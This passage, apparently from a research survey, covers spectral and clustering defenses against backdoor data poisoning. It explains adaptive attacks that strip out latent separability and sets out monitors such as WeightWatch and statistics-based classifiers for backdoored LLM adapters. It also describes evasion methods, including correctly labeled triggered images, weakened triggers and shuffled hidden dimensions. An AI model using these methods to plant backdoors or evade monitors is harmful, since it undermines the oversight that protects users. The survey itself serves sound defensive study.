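Random-matrix theory describes how the largest eigenvalue behaves, but a defender can calculate many other quantities from the same data. Perry, Wein and colleagues (2018), in *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I*, asked when some test can detect a spike reliably, meaning that its rates of false positives and misses both approach zero as the matrix grows.

Their method compares how probable the observed data is with and without a spike. Let L be the ratio of the first probability to the second, and suppose that the average of L² over clean data never exceeds some constant B, however large the matrix. Then for every test,

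detection rate ≤ √(B × false positive rate).

If B is 4, for example, a test with a 1% false positive rate can detect at most 20% of the spikes. As the false positive rate falls toward zero, the detection rate must too, so no test can be reliable.

For a spike in a completely random direction in Gaussian noise, the limit below which no test can reliably detect the spike is the same as the random-matrix limit. Perry and colleagues note that a defender can still do better than chance below this limit by adding up the variances.

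*Signal Detection in High Dimension* (Onatski, Moreira and Hallin, 2012) calculates how much better than chance a test can do when there are several spikes, all below the limit. The table applies its formulas to spikes that are each 80% of the size needed to emerge, with a false positive rate of 5%. The pooled test combines the squared deviations of all the eigenvalues from their expected values. The last two columns give the highest detection rate possible for a test whose result does not change when the coordinate axes are rotated.

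| Number of spikes | Largest eigenvalues only | Pooled test | Best test, noise variance known | Best test, noise variance unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9% | 18% | 11% |
| 5 | 5% | 48% | 97% | 71% |
| 10 | 5% | 94% | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

In every row, the largest eigenvalues detect spikes no more often than they raise false alarms. But a test that combines ten spikes, each undetectable on its own, will almost certainly detect them.

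Being below the threshold hides a group of poisoned examples less well than it hides a spike in Gaussian data. A spike makes every Gaussian example vary slightly more in one direction, but in a poisoned class 5% of the examples account for all the extra variance, so a defender can look for them individually as outliers. Perry and colleagues prove a related result for square symmetric matrices with non-Gaussian noise. Under mild conditions, applying a suitable function to every entry before computing the eigenvalues makes weaker spikes detectable.

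Some backdoors may be undetectable by any test. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) constructs backdoored matrices whose distribution is almost identical to that of ordinary Gaussian matrices.

A signal can be too weak for any efficient test to detect but strong enough for a slower one. *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA for Spiked Random Matrices and Synchronization* (2016) describes problems in which slow procedures succeed below the random-matrix limit but no known efficient algorithm does. Spikes that affect only a few coordinates can create a similar gap between efficient and slow tests.

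*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) finds such a gap in a different security problem, where someone copies a model by querying it from many accounts. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 accounts are colluding, and that signal strength is scaled so that a defender who already knew which accounts they were would need a strength of about 1 to detect the signal. By the paper's formulas, a spectral test needs about 100. Checking every possible set of 100 accounts would lower this to about 33, but there are far too many sets to check.

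### What spreading leaves behind

As in the plane, dividing the poisoned examples into groups barely changes the total excess variance, which stays between 5.7 and 6. A defender can measure the total variance by adding up the variances of all 64 coordinates, without searching for a direction. For clean data the total should be 64, with a sampling error of σ²√(2d/n) = 0.16. An excess of 6 is about 37 times the sampling error, so the defender can easily detect the attack for any number of groups if they know the clean covariance exactly.

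The total is a poor way to find a single spike because it includes the random variation of every direction. A lone spike of 0.2 emerges as a separate eigenvalue but exceeds the sampling error of the total only slightly. Ten spikes of 0.09 produce no separate eigenvalues, but together they add 0.9 to the total, more than five times its sampling error. Pooled tests are therefore most useful when the attacker has divided the signal among many weak directions.

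Onatski and colleagues' formulas also show that dividing a fixed amount of excess variance among more spikes helps an attacker mainly when the defender does not know the noise variance. Suppose the total excess is 0.6, a tenth of that in the example, and there are many more dimensions but d/n is still 0.0128. If the defender knows the noise variance, the best test detects the attack 99% of the time, whether the excess is divided into ten equal spikes or twenty. Further division would not help much, because the total excess alone gives a detection rate of about 98%. If the defender does not know the noise variance, the best detection rate falls from 47% with ten spikes to 18% with twenty.

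A defender can also give each example a pooled score, such as the squared length of its representation. In the idealized class, this averages 64 for clean examples, with a standard deviation of about 11, and 184 for poisoned examples, whichever group they belong to. Measuring lengths would therefore find nearly all the poisoned examples, even with 64 groups. In Tran and colleagues' real data, however, the lengths of clean and poisoned representations overlapped. Uneven variation among clean examples can hide the shift caused by poisoning unless the defender whitens the data first.

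SPECTRE's score is a compromise between pooling every direction and using only the top one. Hayase and colleagues compared the three options on whitened data. With 500 poisoned images in one group, the pooled score missed 3, the top direction missed 118 and the compromise missed none. With 250 images in two groups, they missed 69, 97 and 30 respectively. With 62 images in three groups, they missed 22, 5 and 5. The pooled score thus did better than the top direction with one group and worse with three. Hayase and colleagues explain that a strong signature in real data occupies many directions and a weak one occupies few. The number of triggers is therefore not a good guide to the number of directions the signature occupies.

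### Why the clean baseline is rarely known

An excess of 6 is about 9% of the idealized class's normal total of 64. A defender whose estimate of the normal total could be off by 10% could not tell whether the class was poisoned, even with unlimited data.

Errors of this size are plausible. Tran and colleagues measured a largest singular value that was 17% higher for clean images of birds than for clean images of cats, so one class is not a reliable baseline for another. A separate clean model is not reliable either, because the poison changes the representation the network learns.

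SPECTRE instead estimates the clean covariance from the poisoned data, and Hayase and colleagues measured how much the quality of this estimate matters. Of 250 poisoned images in three groups, the defense found none without whitening, 119 when it whitened with the ordinary covariance of all the examples, and 245 when it used the robust estimate. With a different trigger and 125 poisoned images in two groups, it found 124 using the robust estimate and none using either alternative. The defender had too few examples for the robust estimator's theoretical guarantee to apply, so the evidence that it works here is experimental.

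A small set of trusted examples would help, because the defender could run them through the suspect network and measure their covariance directly. *Testing in high-dimensional spiked models* (2015) derives the best possible performance of tests that must estimate the noise covariance from a second sample. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) uses some clean data to build a practical test for poisoning, but it is still an open question how much such a test needs. The trusted examples must also resemble the rest of the class, or the test will respond to the difference between the two sets.

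The query-monitoring study shows that a pooled test can fail badly with the wrong baseline. The pooled test, which examines all the queries together, worked best when many accounts were colluding, while a spectral test worked best when a moderate number of accounts each sent only a few queries. But when the researchers built the baseline by sampling past accounts independently, the pooled test raised a false alarm every time, and the spectral test did so 31% of the time. Sampling whole periods of past activity preserved the similarities among ordinary accounts and lowered the false alarm rate for the full set of tests to 0.6%.

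A defender who compares only the relative sizes of the eigenvalues does not need to estimate the overall noise level. This works when the attack affects some directions more than others. With 64 equal groups in the idealized class, however, the poison raises the variance in every direction by about 9%, so the relative sizes stay almost the same as in clean data. Judged by its eigenvalues alone, the class would look like a clean one with slightly more variation than usual, although the individual poisoned examples would still be unusually long.

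## Latent separability and the attacks that remove it

In the calculations above, the attacker divided the poisoned examples into groups but left them as far from the clean examples as before. An attacker could also try to shorten that distance. Many defenses rely on latent separability, the assumption that any working backdoor makes poisoned and clean examples form distinct groups in a network's representations. Researchers have since built backdoors that remove most of this separation and still work, first by controlling the training and later by poisoning the data alone.

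### What the assumption says

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie et al., 2022) states the assumption for one class at a time. The defender trains a network on the poisoned data and collects its representations of all examples with a given label. In the attacker's target class, the poisoned and clean examples should form two separate clusters, while every other class should form only one. The defender can then look for a class with two clusters and discard the suspicious cluster.

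This is broader than Tran and colleagues' ε-spectral separability, because the two clusters may differ along a direction other than the top singular vector.

Activation clustering, a defense from 2018, looks for the clusters directly. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (Tan and Shokri, 2019) describes how the defender compresses each representation to 10 to 15 numbers and then splits each class into two clusters. The algorithm always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender needs another way to decide whether one of them is poisoned. The defender can train a new network without the suspicious cluster and see how it classifies the examples in that cluster. If they are labeled as birds but the new network classifies most of them as planes, they were probably mislabeled. Qi and colleagues use a simpler rule, which is to discard any cluster that holds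 less than 35% of its class.

There are two intuitive reasons to expect separate clusters. The first is the amplification argument, that the trigger's signal should be unusually strong because it has to outweigh everything in the picture that suggests a plane. The second is that recognizing the trigger has almost nothing to do with recognizing birds. If a network learns the two as unrelated tasks, nothing leads it to represent their examples alike.

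Experiments mostly support this. Qi and colleagues ran six existing attacks on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images each, or 0.3% of the training data. Some of these attacks were designed to be stealthy, but all six left visibly separate clusters, and SPECTRE found at least 96% of the poisoned images in every case. The researchers measured the separation with the silhouette score. For each example, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own group and b its average distance to the other group. The score is

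(b − a) / max(a, b),

averaged over the examples. It is near 0 when the groups overlap and near 1 when they are far apart. The six attacks scored between 0.26 and 0.47.

### Why a defender has to assume something

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that every defense needs some assumption, because a trigger is just another feature of the data. They pasted hats onto photos of cats in ImageNet, a large image collection. Each altered photo was a fairly plausible picture of a cat and still had the correct label, but networks trained on these photos leaned toward "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a picture of something else.

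An attacker may not need to alter the data. Adding a tennis ball to a photo can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier classify the photo as "tennis ball", and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 image makes a prediction of "deer" more likely. Without further assumptions, a detector has no basis for flagging the hats but not the tennis balls.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the network's average output on examples with a certain feature when exactly k of its training examples have that feature. The output here measures how strongly the network favors the example's label. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

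s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

A rare breed of dog is a strong feature because each new photo of it helps the network a lot, while grass is a weak feature. The researchers trained 100,000 networks on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10 dataset to estimate feature strengths for a simple backdoor.

This definition ties a feature's strength to the success of the attack. The sum of s(k) from k = 0 to p − 1 is g(p) − g(0), the total effect of p poisoned examples, so the average strength is that total divided by p. An attacker can lower the average only by making the backdoor less effective or by poisoning more examples.

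Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if some other feature is stronger than the trigger, it would make a better trigger itself, so a defense has no reason to single out the planted one. This argument is less convincing if the defender wants to know whether somebody tampered with the data, and an attacker might be satisfied with the second-strongest feature.

Feature strength concerns the network's output, whereas latent separability concerns the position of its representations. The trigger has to move a plane's representation far from those of other planes, but a spectral test compares it with those of the birds. The first intuitive argument for separability doesn't account for the possibility that the triggered plane lands among the real birds, where the network would still call it a bird and there would be no separate cluster to find.

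### Training the network to hide the trigger

Tan and Shokri produced such a backdoor by controlling training. While the classifier learned the backdoor, a second network learned to tell triggered inputs from clean ones by their representations, and the classifier was trained to prevent this. The general version of the method is meant to remove every difference that a defense might measure, but an attacker can also tailor it to a particular defense.

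The researchers poisoned 5% of the training images. On CIFAR-10, spectral signatures reduced the success rate of an ordinary backdoor to 1.5%, but the adaptive one still worked 97.3% of the time. After activation clustering, the figures were 1.9% and 96.2%. A third defense removes the neurons that respond most differently to triggered and clean inputs. It eliminated the ordinary backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy, but eliminating the adaptive one reduced accuracy to about 20%, where guessing would give 10%. The adaptive backdoor and the normal task apparently relied on the same neurons.

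The setting is somewhat artificial because spectral signatures and activation clustering both need the poisoned training data, which an attacker who trains the network has no reason to share. A defender who had the data could train a new network on it, and that network would probably separate the poisoned images as usual, because they carried an ordinary trigger with the wrong label. A reliable backdoor can exist without a separate cluster, but an attacker who only supplies data could not have used this method to create such a backdoor.

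### Hiding the trigger through data alone

Qi and colleagues tried to do the same with poisoned data alone, while the victim trained a network from scratch. They made two changes to the usual attack.

The attacker gives some of the triggered images their correct labels, so the network can't fit the data by relying on the trigger alone. It has to combine the trigger with the content of the image, which brings the backdoor task closer to normal classification. The attacker also uses weakened and varied versions of the trigger in the training data and keeps the full-strength trigger for deployment. The stronger trigger restores much of the reliability lost to the correct labels.

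They built two attacks this way. Adap-Blend uses a faint picture laid over the whole image, and Adap-Patch uses small patches. Each attack mislabeled 150 triggered images. Adap-Blend also added 150 triggered images with correct labels, and Adap-Patch added 300. The table compares each attack on CIFAR-10 with a similar one in which all the triggered images are mislabeled.

| Attack | Success with no defense | Found by spectral signatures | Found by activation clustering | Found by SPECTRE |
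|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blended trigger | 89.0% | 53.8% | 0% | 96.4% |
| Adap-Blend | 76.5% | 13.3% | 0% | 6.9% |
| Ordinary patch triggers | 100% | 62.7% | 0% | 94.7% |
| Adap-Patch | 97.5% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |

SPECTRE's results are the best evidence that the adaptation worked. After SPECTRE filtering and retraining, the ordinary blended trigger succeeded 5.7% of the time, compared with 69.0% for Adap-Blend and 94.8% for Adap-Patch. The silhouette scores for the two adaptive attacks fell to 0.11 and 0.09. Accuracy on clean images stayed within half a percentage point of an unpoisoned network's.

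The other two defenses had trouble even without an adaptive attacker. Spectral signatures failed to remove 46% of the images with the ordinary blended trigger, and the backdoor still worked 58.6% of the time after retraining. Activation clustering missed both ordinary attacks completely. With 300 poisoned images instead of 150, it found 85% of those with the ordinary blended trigger, but it also discarded 16% of the clean data. Its failure in the table is therefore largely due to the small number of poisoned images.

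Results also varied with the network and the data. Spectral signatures still found 59% of the Adap-Blend images and 53% of the Adap-Patch images on VGG-16, but only about 3% of either on MobileNet-V2. SPECTRE found none on either network. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, spectral signatures found 74% of the Adap-Patch images but also removed 25% of the clean data. SPECTRE again found none, but on this dataset it also missed every poisoned image in three of four ordinary attacks.

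Oddly, spectral signatures does better than SPECTRE, though it is the cruder defense. SPECTRE discards images only from the class it ranks as most suspicious, while the version of spectral signatures in these tests discards some from every class. When SPECTRE finds no poisoned images at all, it has probably picked the wrong class, so the trace may still have been there.

In the main experiment, when the researchers trained a linear classifier with labels showing which images were poisoned, it could still find a difference between the poisoned and clean images, though a much smaller one than in ordinary attacks. They leave open whether poisoned data alone can ever remove the difference completely.

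### What the attacker gives up

Qi and colleagues measured the tradeoff between stealth and reliability for representations, while Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected the same tradeoff for weights. Qi and colleagues kept the 150 mislabeled Adap-Blend images and varied the number of triggered images with correct labels.

| Correctly labeled triggered images | Success with no defense | Found by SPECTRE | Success after SPECTRE |
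|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 0% | 78.2% |
| 300 | 65.6% | 0% | 57.9% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0% | 62.8% |

With 200 such images, the attacker gives up about 15 percentage points of reliability and escapes SPECTRE entirely. Using more than 200 makes the backdoor less reliable but no harder for SPECTRE to find. The loss is modest, and an attacker who expects SPECTRE would gladly accept it. Adap-Patch lost even less reliability and still worked 97.5% of the time.

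The number of mislabeled images matters too. With only 50, Adap-Blend succeeded 18% of the time. With 1,000, or 2% of the training data, both attacks became much easier to detect, because the network learned a strong signal for the trigger despite the correct labels. But using less poison does not by itself prevent detection. SPECTRE found 84% of the images with the ordinary blended trigger even when there were only 50.

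A backdoor that evades one kind of test can still be caught by another. STRIP, a defense that mixes each incoming input with other images and checks how the prediction changes, caught 99% of inputs carrying the full Adap-Patch trigger, with a false positive rate of 10%. An attacker can evade STRIP more often by using a weaker trigger at deployment, but the backdoor then fails more often. The trigger worked 86.5% of the time when STRIP caught 70% of triggered inputs, 59.7% when it caught 35%, and 25.6% when it caught 5%. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs likely triggers and trains the network to ignore them, reduced the success rate of Adap-Patch to 2.2% but left Adap-Blend at 72.4%. Xu and colleagues found that attacks hidden in the representations can also remain visible in the network's parameters.

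### Shrinking the shift and dividing it

Qi and colleagues' varied triggers give different groups of poisoned examples different shifts. Spreading the trace this way changes the spectrum.

The correct labels make the network less likely to learn a strong signal for the trigger, which should shorten the shift itself. This is better for the attacker than spreading, because it also reduces the total excess variance that a pooled test measures. Halving the length of the shift cuts that excess to a quarter.

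The experiments suggest that the correct labels accounted for most of the drop in detection. Weakening and varying the ordinary blended trigger lowered the share of poisoned samples that SPECTRE found from 96% to 67% without making the backdoor less reliable. Adding only the correct labels lowered that share to 28%, but it also lowered the attack success rate from 89% to 52%. With both changes, SPECTRE found 7% of the poisoned samples and the attack succeeded 76.5% of the time.

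Two other comparisons support this conclusion. The ordinary patch attack in the first table already used several different triggers, and SPECTRE found 95% of its images, which agrees with Hayase and colleagues' results for two and three groups. SPECTRE found 64% of the images in another attack, which uses separate pixels as triggers. Adding correctly labeled images reduced this to 10%, while the attack success rate fell from 88% to 74%.

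Varied triggers may have helped so little on their own because the versions resembled one another, so their shifts were far from perpendicular. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Qi and colleagues did not measure the length or direction of the shifts.

### Mixed results on tabular data

Most of this evidence comes from small images. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) tested spectral signatures on records with many columns, such as loan applications. One trigger, a rare combination of ordinary values in three columns, worked nearly every time on most of the networks and data sets tested, with up to 3% of the records poisoned.

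When attackers did not know about the defense, spectral signatures usually gave poisoned records clearly different scores from clean ones. The exception was HIGGS, a particle physics data set, where the scores overlapped. The trigger values used there already led a clean network to predict the target class in most cases, so poisoning added little. The trigger closely resembled the natural backdoors that Khaddaj and colleagues describe.

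Pleiter and colleagues then tested the defense against an attacker who knew about it and chose trigger values common in the target class. The poisoned records resembled clean records with the same label, and the defense mostly failed to separate them. On HIGGS, the adaptation changed little because the defense had already failed. On CovType, a dataset of forest types on plots of land, the poisoned records moved closer to the clean ones but remained distinguishable.

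Even on CovType, a defender looking for unusual classes could have raised a false alarm, because the scores in at least one clean class had much the same shape as those in the poisoned class. The researchers judged the separation from plots and did not calculate detection rates, so their results are hard to compare with those for images. The results do suggest that an attacker can sometimes get past the defense just by choosing a trigger that suits the target class, without adding any correctly labeled examples.

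### New defenses and how well they were tested

Several newer defenses try to catch attacks like Adap-Patch by measuring something other than the distance between two clusters in one layer. To find poisoned training images, *LFPD* (Guo, Demontis and colleagues, 2024) compares small details of the images themselves, and *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) combines evidence from all of a network's hidden layers. To find backdoored models, *BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) measures how strongly one class's representation dominates another's.

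| Defense | Attacks by Qi and colleagues | Share detected | False positive rate | Attacks designed with this defense in mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFPD | Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, 0.3% of images mislabeled | 100% | 0% to 0.2% | None |
| FLARE | Adap-Patch, 10% poisoning rate | 92.1% | 1.05% | None |
| BARBIE | Both, on four data sets | 99.6% to 100% | 0.29% to 3.65% | Two, but neither targeted its score |

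LFPD exploits a similarity between the attacker's correctly labeled and mislabeled images. Both carry the same kind of trigger, so they share small visual details, which an algorithm can match by comparing corners. During training, the defense pulls the representations of closely matching images together, which draws the poisoned images out of the clean cluster and lets the defender find them as outliers. After the network unlearned those images, the attack success rate fell from 84.4% to 4.8% for Adap-Blend and from 66.1% to 6.3% for Adap-Patch. Guo and colleagues ran five other defenses against the same two attacks, and none could reliably separate the poisoned images from the clean ones.

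The perfect detection rates somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice. Guo and colleagues chose the cutoff that best balanced detections and false alarms, which a real defender could not do without knowing which images were poisoned. The method also needs a small set of clean images. An attacker who knew about the method might choose a trigger without matching corners, but nobody tested that.

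FLARE is based on the observation that poisoned and clean images separate in different layers for different attacks. In one version of the BadNets attack, the network learns to give every triggered image the label of the class after its own. The network must recognize the original class as well as the trigger, so the trigger alone does not determine the label, as in Qi and colleagues' attack. Poisoned and clean images separated clearly in the middle layers, but the separation had faded by the last layer. Activation clustering found almost none of the poisoned images, while FLARE found all of them. FLARE takes the most unusual value from each of the network's feature maps, combines these values across layers, and splits the whole data set into two clusters. It discards the tighter cluster because images that share a trigger tend to lie close together.

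Hou and colleagues tested FLARE on an easier version of Adap-Patch than the original. They used a poisoning rate of 10%, more than 30 times the share of images that Qi and colleagues had mislabeled, and Qi and colleagues had already found that their attacks lost much of their stealth at 2%. FLARE missed 7.9% of about 5,000 poisoned images. The roughly 395 that remained are more than twice as many as Adap-Patch originally mislabeled, and might be enough to keep the backdoor working. Hou and colleagues also tested five other attacks at poisoning rates as low as 2%, and detection fell only slightly, but they did not design an attack against FLARE itself.

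BARBIE needs no training data or other inputs. It reconstructs a typical representation for each class from the network and measures how much of one must be mixed into another to change the answer. If v_b and v_k are the representations of classes b and k, the relative competition score is the smallest β for which the network assigns

(1 − β)v_b + βv_k

to class k. If a mixture has to be 60% cat before the network stops calling it a dog, the dog's score against the cat is 0.6. In an early test, the target class had an unusually high average score after an ordinary patch attack, 0.65, and an unusually low one after Adap-Patch, 0.35. Weakening the trigger's dominance had made the network abnormal in the opposite direction.

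The defender needs clean models to learn what is normal. Zhang and colleagues used about 60 for each data set, which would be a heavy requirement for a hub that hosts many kinds of model.

They also designed two attacks. One made the representations of triggered inputs similar to those of clean inputs from the target class, and the other spread them widely. BARBIE detected at least 99.7% of the resulting models in every test. Both attacks changed the distances between representations, which older defenses measure. Neither was designed to bring the competition score into the normal range, which an attacker who knows exactly how BARBIE works would aim to do. By the standard of Athalye and colleagues, BARBIE has therefore not yet faced a fully adaptive attack.

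DRUPE, an attack from other researchers, gives some reason for caution. It targets encoders, networks that produce representations for other classifiers to use, and makes the overall distribution of poisoned representations match the clean one. BARBIE detected 74% of the models attacked with DRUPE in one task and 86% in another, with a false positive rate of about 6%. It detected 98% and 99% of the models attacked with an older encoder attack that does not match the distributions.

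## Finding backdoors in the spectrum of a weight change

A spectral test can also look for a backdoor in ΔW, the change that fine-tuning made to a model's weights. Tests on ΔW have detected every backdoor in some experiments but have done no better than chance in others, even when nobody was trying to evade them.

### Why a narrow rule leaves a concentrated trace

Zhong and Raghunathan give a simple argument for why learning one narrow thing changes a weight matrix along one direction. Suppose gradient descent trains a matrix M on a single input vector a. The loss depends on M only through the output Ma, so the gradient at each step has the form gaᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. The vector g changes from step to step, but a does not. After T steps with learning rate η, the total change is

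ΔW = −η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)aᵀ.

This is a single piece of the form σuvᵀ, however long the training lasts.

A real backdoor is trained on many examples, which may share only the trigger and the response. Suppose there are 100 examples, and each pushes the output in the same direction with strength 1. Each activation vector has a part of length 1 from the trigger and a part of length 3 from the rest of the text. The trigger parts all point the same way, so their sum has length 100. If the other parts are at right angles to one another, their sum has length only 3 × √100 = 30. ΔW is then a single piece of strength √(100² + 30²) = 104, and its input direction has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the trigger's. If the 100 examples had completely unrelated inputs and responses, they would instead produce 100 separate pieces of strength 3.2.

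Real training is messier because the activations that reach a layer shift as earlier layers learn, and common optimizers do more than add up gradients. Benign fine-tuning is often narrow too. A classifier that always answers with one of two words also receives many similar updates, so a concentrated ΔW does not by itself indicate a backdoor.

A defender can use the trace while the model is running by checking whether a prompt strongly activates one of the top directions of ΔW. This can block an attack, but the defender has to run a suspect model and may learn of the backdoor only when someone uses the trigger. Alternatively, the defender can reduce ΔW to a few summary statistics and classify the adapter before anyone runs it. This takes little enough compute to use on a public hub, but it requires other adapters for comparison.

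### Monitoring prompts with WeightWatch

Zhong and Raghunathan's monitoring method, WeightWatch, has five steps:

1. In each layer, subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights for the two matrices that write to the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads and adds to. One is the output matrix of the attention part and the other is the output matrix of the feed-forward part.
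2. Decompose each difference and keep the output directions u of its 20 strongest pieces, which gives 40 directions per layer. Ignore the last three layers.
3. Run the model on ordinary prompts. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activations, keeping separate ranges for the user's text and the model's.
4. Flag a new input if any token falls outside a recorded range by more than a small tolerance, then widen the range to include it.
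5. Optionally, remove the flagged direction from the activations to push the model back toward its normal behavior.

The method keeps 20 directions per matrix because the backdoor may not be in the strongest one. In one model that researchers had backdoored through poisoned human feedback, a direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts from the rest was the 12th strongest in its matrix. Using the main directions of the activations instead worked when the data included 313 triggered prompts but failed with 10, and a defender who does not know the trigger would normally have none.

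False positives become rarer as the monitor sees more ordinary prompts. For any one direction, the latest of n similar prompts is equally likely to rank anywhere among them, so it sets a new minimum or maximum with probability 2/n. With t directions, the false positive rate is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 29 × 40 = 1,160 monitored directions, so after 45,000 prompts the bound is about 5%, or about 10% if the ranges for the user and the model count separately. The measured rates were much lower, at most 1.4%, presumably because an unusual prompt tends to be extreme in many directions at once.

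This bound assumes that future prompts resemble past ones. The calibration prompts must also be free of triggers, since a trigger among them widens the ranges the monitor treats as normal. For the same reason, the monitor might miss a trigger the second time an attacker uses it. The detection rates below are for a trigger's first use.

### Results by training method

The test models refuse harmful requests unless the trigger appears. The table shows how often WeightWatch flagged a triggered request, first from the prompt alone and then by the end of the model's response. Average false positive rates on ordinary conversations were between 0.2% and 1.04%.

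| Training method | Trigger | Flagged from prompt | Flagged by end of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 100% | 100% |
| LoRA | Several words together | 100% | 100% |
| LoRA | Any one of several words | 27% | 67% |
| LoRA | Phrase giving the year | 100% | 100% |
| LoRA | Phrase naming a topic | 97% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning | One word | 82% | 99% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 38% | 56% |
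| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 47% | 73% |
| Reinforcement learning from poisoned feedback | One word | 99.7% | 99.8% |

Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the one weak LoRA result to trigger words that were common in the calibration prompts. When they trained a similar adapter with rarer words, the share flagged from the prompt rose to 53%, but the share flagged by the end of the response rose only from 67% to 70%. Common words explain only part of the failure. Having several alternative triggers may also make the backdoor harder to detect.

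Full fine-tuning planted the backdoor at around step 250, but the averages for full fine-tuning include earlier checkpoints. From step 300 onward, WeightWatch flagged 98% of responses when the trigger was one word, 72% when it was two words together and 80% when it was either of two words. Results still varied widely between training runs. At step 400, WeightWatch flagged every response from one model with a two-word trigger and only 17% of those from another.

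LoRA's low rank may explain why backdoors trained with it are easier to monitor. If an adapter's rank is 20 or less, WeightWatch's 20 directions cover everything the adapter can add through that matrix. Full fine-tuning can use thousands of directions, so the backdoor may lie outside the top 20.

The directions carry information that is missing from the overall size of the change. On the five models trained with poisoned feedback, a simpler monitor measured how far the fine-tuned model's activations had moved from the base model's. At a 2% false positive rate, it caught between 11.5% and 97% of triggered prompts, while WeightWatch caught at least 98.7%. Subtracting the base model's weights also makes detection more reliable. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights directly, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

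WeightWatch responds to whatever the fine-tuning emphasized, harmful or not. In three models that developers had trained to forget certain topics, it flagged between 36% and 95% of questions about those topics. In ordinary commercial models, its top directions responded to requests for marketing plans and prompts for image generators. An alarm shows that a prompt involves something the fine-tuning changed, but the defender still has to find out what.

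*LoRAScan* (2026) instead measures how strongly a prompt activates the first of LoRA's two thin matrices, which compresses the layer's input. In all 75 adapters tested, triggered prompts typically caused larger activation spikes than clean ones. The share of attacks that a monitor could block also depends on how much the spikes from clean prompts vary.

### Reading the directions as words

A defender can try to translate the top directions of ΔW into words without waiting for a triggered prompt. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared ways of doing this on backdoored versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. The simplest applies the model's output layer to a direction from the middle of the network, ignoring the later layers. The most successful method first multiplies the direction by a matrix that approximates the average effect of those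 layers. With this method, a word describing the backdoor's behavior appeared among the top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

This score compares translation methods and is not a detection rate, because the researchers knew which word to look for. A defender would have to notice that word among many unrelated lists. Weak backdoors may not be readable at all. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues looked for the attacker's chosen output among the top 20 words for the strongest direction in one matrix, counting a missing word as rank 21. The output's average rank was 4.75 when 5% of the training data was poisoned, but 20.35 when 1% was.

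Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that WeightWatch is not adversarially robust. They give the example of an attacker who consistently shuffles the order of the model's hidden dimensions. The model behaves exactly as before, but subtracting the base weights to get ΔW now compares unrelated numbers. They point out that this would make ΔW suspiciously large, so a defender could notice the shuffling. Petrowitsch and colleagues confirmed that reordering hidden units hides a backdoor from weight-based methods, but not from methods that compare the two models' activations or outputs on ordinary text.

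### Classifying adapters from five statistics

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues classify whole adapters without running them. They compute five statistics of ΔW for each of the four attention matrices in one layer:

- The largest singular value, σ₁.
- The Frobenius norm, √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …), which measures the overall size of the change.
- The spectral concentration, σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₂ + …).
- The spectral entropy, −Σpᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the total that belongs to σᵢ. It is highest when all the singular values are equal.
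- The kurtosis of the matrix's entries, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest.

Two simple rank-4 matrices show what the first four measure.

| Singular values | Largest | Frobenius norm | Concentration | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.61, 3.61, 3.61, 3.61 | 3.61 | 7.21 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 7 | 7.21 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

The two changes are equally large overall, but one piece dominates the second. Kurtosis depends on the individual entries, so rotating the coordinate axes would change it but not the other four statistics.

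The result is 20 numbers per adapter. The researchers then trained a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability, to tell clean adapters from backdoored ones. For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, they fitted and calibrated it on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters and tested it on 50 more of each. It classified all 300 test adapters correctly.

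The test was fairly easy because its backdoored adapters used the same two kinds of trigger and the same poisoning rates as the calibration set, and its clean adapters came from four of the same eight data sets. The test was also small. Even with no false alarms among 50 clean adapters, the actual false positive rate for one base model could be as high as about 6%, which would be far too high for a hub with millions of models.

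No single statistic would have been enough. The table shows each statistic's AUROC on the calibration adapters, averaged over the four matrices. The researchers counted a difference in either direction as a success, so these figures cannot fall below 0.5.

| Statistic | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
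| Spectral concentration | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Spectral entropy | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Kurtosis | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

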